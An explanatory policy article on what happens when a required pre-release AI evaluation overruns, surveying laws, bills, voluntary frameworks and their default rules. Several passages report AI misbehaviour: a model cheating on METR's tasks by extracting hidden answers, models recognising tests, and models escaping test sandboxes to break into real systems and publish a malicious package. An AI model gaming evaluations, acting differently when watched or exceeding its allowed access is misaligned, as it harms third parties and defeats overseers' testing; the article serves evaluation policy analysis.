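# What an AI developer should do when a required pre-deployment evaluation cannot be finished in time

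## Which evaluations are required, and before which step

Developers of the most powerful AI models test them for dangerous abilities before putting them into use, and a growing number of laws, contracts and company policies require this. The tests do not always finish in time. Suppose a company has trained a model and announced a release date. In its published safety policy, the company promised to test whether the model could help a novice build a biological weapon, and it gave an outside organisation three weeks to run that test. The day before the release, half of the test is still to run, the results so far are inconclusive, and customers are waiting.

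The company can delay the release, or pause training if it is still going on. It can seek a waiver, which is permission to take a step without the evaluation normally required, usually on conditions. It can apply the safeguards meant for a dangerous model because the tests have not ruled the danger out (precautionary classification). It can accept an activity cap, which limits users, computing power or uses so that activity does not get ahead of testing. Or it can rely on substitute evidence, such as its own tests or results from a similar model. Which of these options it may choose depends on the default rule, which governs what may happen if the evaluation is unfinished at its deadline. Many requirements contain no such rule, and some of the best-known "requirements" are voluntary.

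### What an evaluation measures, and how an audit differs

A required evaluation is a test or audit that a developer must complete before a given step, under a law, a contract or its own published policy. One kind is the capability test, which measures what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. The harms considered are fairly standard by now. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine regulatory frameworks, found that every US state bill it examined covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control.

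Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, such as whether it hides its actions or leaves its test environment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Testers can also measure the safeguards around a model by trying to get past its refusals and the monitoring that should catch misuse. These tests can finish at different times, so a developer may know by the release date that its model can write working attack code but not whether its safeguards would keep that code from a determined user.

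An audit examines the company, checking whether it has followed its published safety procedures, kept its records and protected its systems. The auditor may do all this without running the model. A company can therefore pass its yearly audit before it has finished testing its newest model, or fail one despite having tested a model thoroughly. Laws and press reports often use "independent testing" and "independent audit" interchangeably, but the difference determines whether a law applies to a developer's unfinished evaluation.

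The evaluator may be a government body, an independent organisation or the developer's own team. The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department; Britain has its AI Security Institute. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in November that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. California recently enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News.

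### The steps from training to release

An evaluation can come before any of several steps, and the choice of step changes what the evaluation can find out.

The earliest step that an evaluation can precede is the start of a training run. No model exists yet, so the developer can only assess the risk by forecasting from earlier or smaller models and by checking its own security. During the run, the developer can test intermediate versions and use the results to decide whether to continue. Most rules for these early steps are still proposals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 30 November 2026 for mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported.

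Internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often begins well before outsiders see the model. A requirement that applies only at release does not cover problems that arise in that period, or the use of a new model to help build its successor, which the field calls recursive self-improvement. Amodei tentatively suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for that use.

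Release means making the model available outside the company, usually in stages. A limited release goes to chosen customers. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Mythos, a model good at finding software vulnerabilities, to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before wider availability. A general release opens the model to the public, normally through the company's own servers, and the company can still add restrictions or switch the model off if a late evaluation finds a problem. The company loses that control if it publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that determine the model's output, because anyone who has copied them can run the model without the developer. An evaluation finished after the weights are published can do little more than warn people.

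### Who requires what

The table sets out the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Binding? | Does it apply before release? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Yes | Yes. The developer must evaluate the model and reduce its risks | No approval step, but the European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Yes for the developer's own risk assessment; outside evaluation is optional | Not for want of an outside evaluation |
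| California's SB 53 | Yes | Same pattern as RAISE | Not for want of an outside evaluation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, with annual independent audits from 2028 | The audit follows the calendar, whatever the release date | Not through the audit |
| US framework under the executive order of 2 June 2026 | No | Yes, with government access for up to 30 days | No |
| Companies' own safety policies | As promises; some laws add force | Depends on the policy | Yes, if the company keeps to it |

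Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. CSIS concluded that the EU regime covers more models and a wider set of harms than any current US state law. The Act does not require an evaluator from outside the company. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, asks for one, with exceptions that matter to a company going ahead under a waiver. A developer does not need the Commission's approval before release, but the Commission can afterwards demand that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

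According to CSIS, New York and California both wrote mandatory third-party evaluation into a bill and then removed it before passage. The first version of New York's RAISE Act included the requirement, but the legislature dropped it from the final text after fierce opposition. California's SB 53 gained a similar requirement in July 2025 and later lost it. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept outside review mandatory. A Michigan bill would also require it, though CSIS notes that the bill is far from approval and the provision may be removed, as it was in California. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its duties do not yet bind developers in New York.

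All nine frameworks in the CSIS comparison expect the developer to assess a model's risks and take measures against them before release, but the developer largely decides what counts as enough. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies gain the power to check what the companies claim. A developer whose evaluation has overrun therefore has to look first at its own published framework. If the framework promises a finished test before release, SB 53 obliges a large developer to keep that promise. If it promises only "appropriate" testing, the developer has more freedom to decide what to finish before release.

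That makes company policies more important than their voluntary origin suggests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated such policies in 2025. It also notes that most risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to turn parts of it into law. Of everything in the table, a company policy is the most likely to tie a specific step to a specific test result. It is also the easiest to change, because the company that wrote it can rewrite it, and an approaching release date gives the company an obvious reason to do so.

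### The June 2026 executive order and its unpublished framework

The federal government has its own arrangement for reviewing models early, under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days to review advanced models. The White House called off a planned signing in May over worries about innovation, and the final text cut the period to 30 days.

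Under the official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", a limited release like the one Anthropic gave Mythos. The public release may come weeks later. The report cited above, like much of the coverage, instead describes the 30 days as coming before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offers the government five days is still within the terms of the order. The text does not cover developers that release a model to the public without first releasing it to partners.

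Agencies first develop a classified set of benchmarks for a model's cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The Director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, then determines whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer can then offer access and work with the government to choose the partners who will see the model early. Because the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, the order's benchmarking process does not include tests for help with biological weapons, like the unfinished one in the opening example.

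Participation is voluntary throughout. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The order gives the government's testers no power to delay the model's release if they run out of time. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

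The White House has not published the framework, so how it handles an unfinished review is unknown. The order set a deadline of 1 August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed the framework was final and said the White House would discuss it with industry partners, but gave no details of its contents. On 3 August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start to use it. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News (2026) reported on it again on 10 September, and no later report of its publication has surfaced.

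Secrecy also hurts developers. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the text published, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview that big companies received. A small developer cannot plan its test schedule around terms it has never read. Classifying the benchmarks may be justified, since a published test of attack skills could help attackers or let developers train to the test. The case for classifying the procedural rules, including what happens on day 31, seems weaker.

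CAISI also has separate voluntary agreements with individual companies that provide for testing before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since joined, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

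### Federal law and the proposals to change it

As of early December 2026, no known US federal law requires developers to finish an evaluation before releasing a model. Much of the American debate over unfinished evaluations is therefore about bills and voluntary promises.

The government can still block access to a model by other means. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the voluntary order, it issued an export control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, according to CSIS. The directive did not rest on any general duty to finish an evaluation, so a developer could face such an order whether or not it has completed its required tests.

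Several current proposals would add to this kind of emergency power. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November, with authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, but only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. These powers depend on evidence of danger, which an unfinished evaluation may not have produced, so a developer could release a partly tested model and leave the government without the evidence it needs to stop it.

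Other proposals would require testing itself. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require review by the National Security Agency before deployment, but its deadline rule considerably weakens that requirement. OpenAI called in June for mandatory pre-release testing by CAISI. The Decoder suspects mixed motives, since compulsory review would favour large, well-funded companies. In California, a report that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November recommends independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. This would bring the early steps under state rules for the first time, but the recommendations are not yet binding.

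Congress is unlikely to settle the matter quickly. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is already reworking one of the main bills, the FRONTIER Act, to add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. But the president can still veto bills, and most need 60 votes in the Senate. Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) expects state laws to keep setting the compliance baseline and advises companies not to pause their state programmes in the hope of federal relief.

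The nearest deadlines come from another voluntary agreement, the AI safety accord between the White House and SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The announced milestones do not include finishing an evaluation before any particular release.

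## Why an evaluation may be unfinished

A developer can reach its deadline without a finished evaluation for five reasons: it couldn't find anyone able to run the test, the evaluator was late, the developer gave the evaluator too little time or access, the evaluation ran to its end without giving a usable answer, or someone stopped it because running it was dangerous. An extra month would help in only some of these cases, and a rule that treats them all alike can reward a developer for giving the evaluator too little time or access.

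### No evaluator can run the test

Some tests need rare skills, a security clearance or materials that few organisations can buy. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models for others, had been asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which a model must find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that to do this responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. At those prices, a benchmark of 40 flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran a model on it.

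One leading AI company dismissed the concern and told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save the money by running the test on other people's systems.

In other cases an evaluator is willing but has no test hard enough for the model. Cisco built an internal benchmark for its new security models because it had no better way to measure them. In July, Anthropic dropped the CyberGym benchmark from its published results because the best models score at or near the maximum, so it can't distinguish between them.

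The developer is not obviously at fault if it started looking for an evaluator early and offered to pay. A company that starts looking a week before release has shown only that nobody was free that week. Waiting alone does not help either, because somebody has to fund and build the missing test.

### The evaluator is late

An evaluation may also be unfinished because the evaluator is late, even though the developer handed over the model on the agreed day with the agreed access. In this case, the test works and the evaluator knows how to run it, so more time would solve the problem. The evaluator or its funder is at fault.

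No public report has surfaced of a government or independent evaluator overrunning an agreed deadline for a leading model. The situation at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, suggests how it could happen. According to a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the new executive order. Experts called the centre underfunded compared with similar bodies abroad. It had also lost a director in April, a former Anthropic researcher whom the White House asked to resign days after he took over.

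CAISI kept testing models internally, so the instruction did not directly reduce the number of evaluations it could finish. But it made delays harder to verify, because if a developer claims that the government is still working on its model, outsiders can no longer check by looking for a published assessment. According to the same report, officials also disagreed over whether CAISI or a new group led by security agencies should do the work. A developer could lose weeks while they settle this, a delay that has little to do with workload. OpenAI wanted CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities.

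### The developer gives too little time or access

An unfinished evaluation looks much the same to a customer or a regulator whether the developer allowed too little time for it or the evaluator failed to finish it. In both cases, part of the work is missing on the release date.

Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time with a model before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model, and the developer limits how many requests they can send through it. For example, a test that needs 50,000 requests takes ten days if a tester can send 5,000 a day. A tester who has only three days will finish less than a third of it, and hiring more staff will not help. Larger tests also use more computing power, which some evaluators can no longer afford.

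Access also covers which versions of the model an evaluator can test. When OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol tested in June, it gave the evaluator the final version, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual guardrails) and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the working text it produces before an answer. An evaluator with only the public version might measure the model's refusals and miss what it can do when it doesn't refuse.

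A developer can also refuse access altogether. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for vetted users, on 1 September 2026. It did not let Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test the model first, according to a Financial Times story summarised in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Anthropic had previously given AISI its models at several stages of development and had changed its defences because of the institute's findings. AISI can still find problems after a launch, as Ticong notes, but the developer can no longer change the safeguards before anyone uses the model.

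The reason for the refusal is not public. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that similar American organisations did get access. A Russian-language account of the same story, Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, says some British officials suspected that the US administration had asked Anthropic to hold the model back. Nobody has confirmed this, and Anthropic declined to comment. AISI did get OpenAI's Astra model before its release that month. But by 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) had relayed reports that the institute would not get new models from either company.

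If the officials' suspicion is right, a government caused the gap and Anthropic could not have closed it alone. If not, Anthropic is responsible. In either case, an extension would not help AISI, because it has no model to test. More time does help when the only problem is that the developer set a short testing window, and the developer can grant that time.

Evaluators have good reason not to complain publicly about these limits. Companies give them access voluntarily, and "you have to stay on their good side", as Lawrence Chan told Axios. He sees the short windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks as consequences of that dependence. Chan could speak freely because he had left METR, the independent organisation that tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers who complained of having days instead of weeks did so anonymously.

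Contracts add to the pressure on evaluators. METR (2026) published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says that both sides understood this review as a check for confidential information and that it did not change METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

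A regulator that waits for evaluators to complain will probably hear too little, because evaluators may be reluctant to accuse a company whose next model they hope to test. It would learn more from a dated record of when the developer handed over the model, which versions it supplied and how many requests it allowed. The regulator could then tell whether the evaluator was slow or the developer gave it too little time or access.

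### The result is inconclusive

METR had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol but still could not measure its 50% time horizon. This is METR's main measure, and it means the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. The model cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon estimate therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating.

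| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; the estimate is beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and the highest at nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Discarding the cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval stretches to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

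Another month of the same testing would not have solved this. More runs might narrow each interval, but they would also produce more cheating to classify, and the estimates differ mainly because of how METR counts the cheating. METR would have to repair the tasks or write new ones. Part of the repair may be simple, since METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions also affect how often a model cheats. More time can help with an inconclusive result only if the evaluator uses it to change the test.

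METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may well be correct, but it is weaker evidence than the measurement METR set out to make.

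It is hard to blame either party alone for a result like this. OpenAI trained a model that cheats, and METR's tasks left room for cheating, but neither withheld effort or access.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make a result unreliable even when the model does not cheat, because a model that behaves well in a test it recognises may behave differently with real users. Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests models for deception, reportedly gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 because the model recognised the tests too readily for the results to mean much. In the system card, its published description of the model and its tests, Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the subjects it investigated. If the report about Apollo is accurate, repeating the same tests would have added little. Apollo would have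 needed more realistic tests, and a later model might recognise those too.

Sometimes the developer decides a result is inconclusive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and its general-access twin, Fable 5.1, includes a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign on its own. A version trained to help with any request scored in the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as its targets. Both objections are reasonable, but Anthropic also stood to gain from them, since it released the model on the card's date. Such a label is easier to trust when the developer decides before the test which scores will count and who will judge them.

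### Running the test is unsafe

In a test of hacking ability, a model is told to break into computers, usually with its safeguards switched off so that the evaluator can see what the model can do. This is safe only while the model stays inside the test environment. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from such an environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July Anthropic began to review its past tests and stopped all its cyber evaluations.

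Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information by attacking fictional companies. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

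Anthropic and Irregular share the fault, since neither noticed the open connection and live monitoring would have exposed it sooner. But a correct setup would not remove every danger. On 4 August AISI reported unauthorised actions in tests where it had deliberately given the models internet access. It counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Ticong, and 17 involved Mythos 5.

Accounts differ on which evaluations were halted. Anthropic's post of 30 July refers to all cyber evaluations, while Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) mentions only those that could access the internet. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a pause in external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and a brief pause in internal ones. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that the external evaluations had resumed,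 and Reuters reported that they had been paused for "several weeks". Anthropic has not given the exact date they resumed.

Anthropic released one model during this period, Claude Opus 5, on 24 July, the day after the halt began. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports five cyber capability tests and includes a report from AISI, which had tested an earlier version of the model on simulated networks. So most of the testing had probably finished before the halt. Anthropic does not mention the halt in the card's summary or in its account of these tests, so a reader cannot tell whether the halt cut any of the testing short.

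The same card shows why an outside test is worth having. Anthropic concluded from its own benchmarks that Opus 5 had weaker cyber capabilities than Mythos 5, but AISI found that the two performed similarly on its simulated networks.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, one day after Anthropic announced that external tests had resumed, so Anthropic must have prepared them at least partly during the halt. Anthropic calls their cyber capabilities the strongest of any model it has released, but it reports no outside test of them in the card's cyber chapter. A benchmark built by Irregular, which appeared in the Opus 5 card, is also missing. Outside firms did try to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards, and METR tested its ability to do AI research, so the gap is specifically in cyber capability testing.

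In the chapter, Anthropic does not explain the missing tests or mention the halt. The halt, the refusal to give AISI access, or both may have caused the gap. American organisations may also have run unpublished tests. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low" because the incidents had made the company less certain.

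If a test is unsafe to run, more time helps only if someone uses it to make the test safe. For example, Anthropic built an automatic monitor that blocks a model's escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests into stronger isolation and asked outside evaluators to keep models off the internet by default, state clearly which targets are allowed and watch each run live.

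These precautions make evaluations less realistic. Anthropic tested Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in a simulation of the situation that led Mythos 5 to attack real systems, to learn how newer models would behave in it. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates that Anthropic calls concerning. They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

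## What happens when the deadline passes: rules that block release and rules that allow it

A default rule has two pure forms. Under a blocking rule, the developer cannot release the model until the reviewer clears it, however long that takes. Under deemed clearance, the developer may release the model if the reviewer has not finished by the deadline.

Many AI rules neither automatically block release when the deadline passes nor authorize it. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a company that releases a model before finishing the required tests may be breaking the law, but it does not need anyone's permission first. In practice, this is much like deemed clearance, where approval is automatic if the regulator misses its deadline, except that the developer carries the legal risk.

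### How each rule affects a slow reviewer and a late developer

A blocking rule puts little pressure on the reviewer to finish quickly. Officials who clear a model that later helps someone attack a hospital will have to explain themselves in public. If they hold back a harmless model for three months, the delay hurts the developer and its customers, but few other people will notice. A cautious reviewer therefore has reason to ask for one more test. Because every day the developer wastes delays its own release, it will want to hand over the model early, answer questions quickly and allow the evaluator enough requests.

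Under deemed clearance, the reviewer has to work to a deadline and has reason to start with the most serious risks. But an understaffed agency, or one whose leaders would rather not offend a large company, can let the deadline pass without ever taking a position on the model. A developer that expects a bad result also gains from delay. A test that needs 50,000 requests takes 10 days at 5,000 requests a day, which fits easily into a 30-day review. If the developer allows only 1,000 a day, it can release the model on day 31 with two-fifths of the test still to run.

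Lawmakers have some standard fixes for this. They can start the clock only when the submission is complete, so that a developer gains nothing by submitting a model without its documents. They can stop the clock while the reviewer waits for missing information. They can also allow one extension, which accommodates a good-faith delay without letting the review go on indefinitely.

The first two repairs let the reviewer turn deemed clearance into a block. In 1960 American drug law still used deemed clearance, so a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stepped in. When the Merrell company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. She had doubts about the drug but no proof that it was dangerous. When doctors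 in Europe and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, Merrell still could not sell it in the United States, although the company had given samples to more than a thousand American doctors under the looser rules for drug trials. Kelsey was right, but a reviewer who was merely slow could have used the same method to delay a drug.

None of these repairs deals with an inconclusive result like METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a law counts such an evaluation as finished, it has to specify whether the developer may release the model. If it counts the evaluation as unfinished and uses deemed clearance, a developer can benefit from its model cheating on tests.

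### The American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act contains the clearest example of deemed clearance in a current AI bill. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), according to MeriTalk. A developer would have to give the NSA its model, with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing it and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

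The NSA would have 30 days for each review, and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes a single 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. But if the government did not finish the review in the time allowed, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

Suppose a company submits its model on 1 March and the NSA uses its extension, so the review must end by 30 April. If the NSA finishes on 28 April and recommends stronger safeguards against attacks on power grids, the company generally has to put them in place before release. If the NSA makes the same recommendation on 3 May, the company may already have released the model without them. A developer with a dangerous model is therefore better off if the review overruns than if the NSA finishes it on time.

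How much this matters depends on details that Commerce might have to settle in its regulations. MeriTalk does not report whether the 30 days would start only once the NSA had everything the developer was required to provide, or whether they would pause while the developer answered questions. Without such rules, a developer could leave the NSA less time for its review by sending documents late. The regulations could also let the NSA issue binding recommendations in stages, so that its cyber findings would apply even if the biological tests were still running.

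Deemed clearance does make the bill easier to defend against the charge that it would let the government stall AI development. When Gottheimer announced the bill, he said it "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation". But he also argues that voluntary testing cannot replace government review, and his bill would let a company release an unreviewed model if the NSA was too busy to review it by the deadline. The bill is before two House committees and will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

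### Senate bills and the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the Secure AI Development Act, which his office said would establish "a mandatory secure testing environment" for the most advanced models before deployment (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026). The text of the US Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require developers to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. But it would not require the NSA to finish testing in that time, and the developer could release the model on day 22 even if testing had barely started.

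The bill's penalty for breaking the access rule is oddly drafted. The fine is at least $100,000 for each day the model is available without the NSA's security guidance, which the bill describes as voluntary. A developer that gave access on time would apparently owe nothing even if the guidance never came, but one that gave access late could owe more the longer the NSA took to issue it. Before suing, the Attorney General would have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and hand it to the NSA. At the minimum rate, a month on the market would cost about $3 million, which a large developer might choose to pay.

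Another Senate bill, to create an AI Safety Board, would have required 45 days of access before release, but opponents blocked it in September 2026. It would have given evaluators more than twice as long as Warner's July bill. But if evaluators are still testing when an access period ends, the developer can go ahead with release unless the law also requires a decision or forbids release without one.

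John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has been negotiating a third Senate proposal with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report from September, says the proposal would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

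On that description, officials would have to judge a model unsafe before they could block it. That judgment would be hard to make with an unfinished evaluation, and even harder to defend in court. Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants the government to be able to halt models that pose a catastrophic risk, according to Lau and colleagues, and a law like that would have the same problem. An unfinished evaluation would stop a release only if the law made the missing result itself a reason to block. Klobuchar has said that any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test models, which might lead to such a provision.

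The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill also provides for an "assessment", which the US House's *The Frontier Act* defines as a licensed outside body's review of a very large developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and response to the risks it finds. This is closer to an audit than to a test of a model, so it would not stop the release of a model whose testing is unfinished.

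### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

The proposal that deals most directly with unfinished evaluations comes from a developer. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposes that large developers regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, starting within six months of a law's enactment. One of its enforcement options would let a government agency act if a required evaluation has not been completed and published, or if the evaluator did not have enough time or access to do it properly.

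The agency could fine the developer or bar it from deploying "further" covered models until it corrected the violation. It could restrict a model already in use, but only in extreme cases. The outside evaluator would review the developer's latest risk report, which is due at least every six months, rather than test each model before release. A developer could therefore release a model in March with no outside evaluation finished and not be blocked until it tried to release the next one. A block might still hurt a company that releases models often, such as Anthropic, which released Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 less than six weeks apart.

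Under this scheme, the developer would be in violation even if the evaluator caused the delay, though the agency could presumably consider that when choosing a remedy. The developer could also turn some evaluators away. For example, Anthropic's refusal to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 would not be a violation if another qualified evaluator had good access. If an evaluator completed and published an evaluation that gave no usable measurement, that alone would not give the agency a reason to act.

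Anthropic suggests several safeguards against misuse of these powers. One would let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. This makes an unfinished evaluation more useful to a regulator than it would be under the Senate draft, because it is much easier to prove that a report is missing than that a model is dangerous. Another would make the agency go to court. If the risk were imminent, the agency might impose a temporary block. As with deemed clearance, the block would end after a set period unless the reviewer, in this case a court, upheld it.

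Anthropic presents all this as options for lawmakers to combine, and would let them start with a lighter version. It also acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Until one does, a rule that treats every unfinished evaluation as a violation would be hard to apply fairly.

### Chemicals, drugs and share offerings

American regulators have used both kinds of rule for decades. At least twice, Congress has replaced a rule that allowed release when the deadline passed with one that blocked it, for drugs in 1962 and for new chemicals in 2016.

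| Step | Time for review | If the regulator does not finish |
|---|---|---|
| Making a new chemical, before 2016 | 90 days, extendable to 180 | The company may start |
| Making a new chemical, since 2016 | 90 days, extendable to 180 | The company must wait, and usually gets its fee back |
| Selling a new drug | Target of 6 or 10 months for most new drugs | The company must wait |
| Testing a new drug on people | 30 days | The company may start |
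| Selling shares to the public | 20 days | The company may sell, though most agree to wait |

Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made formal safety determinations on only about a fifth of the new chemicals that companies submitted, by its own account. It screened the others, but a company could bring a chemical to market without a finding that the chemical was safe.

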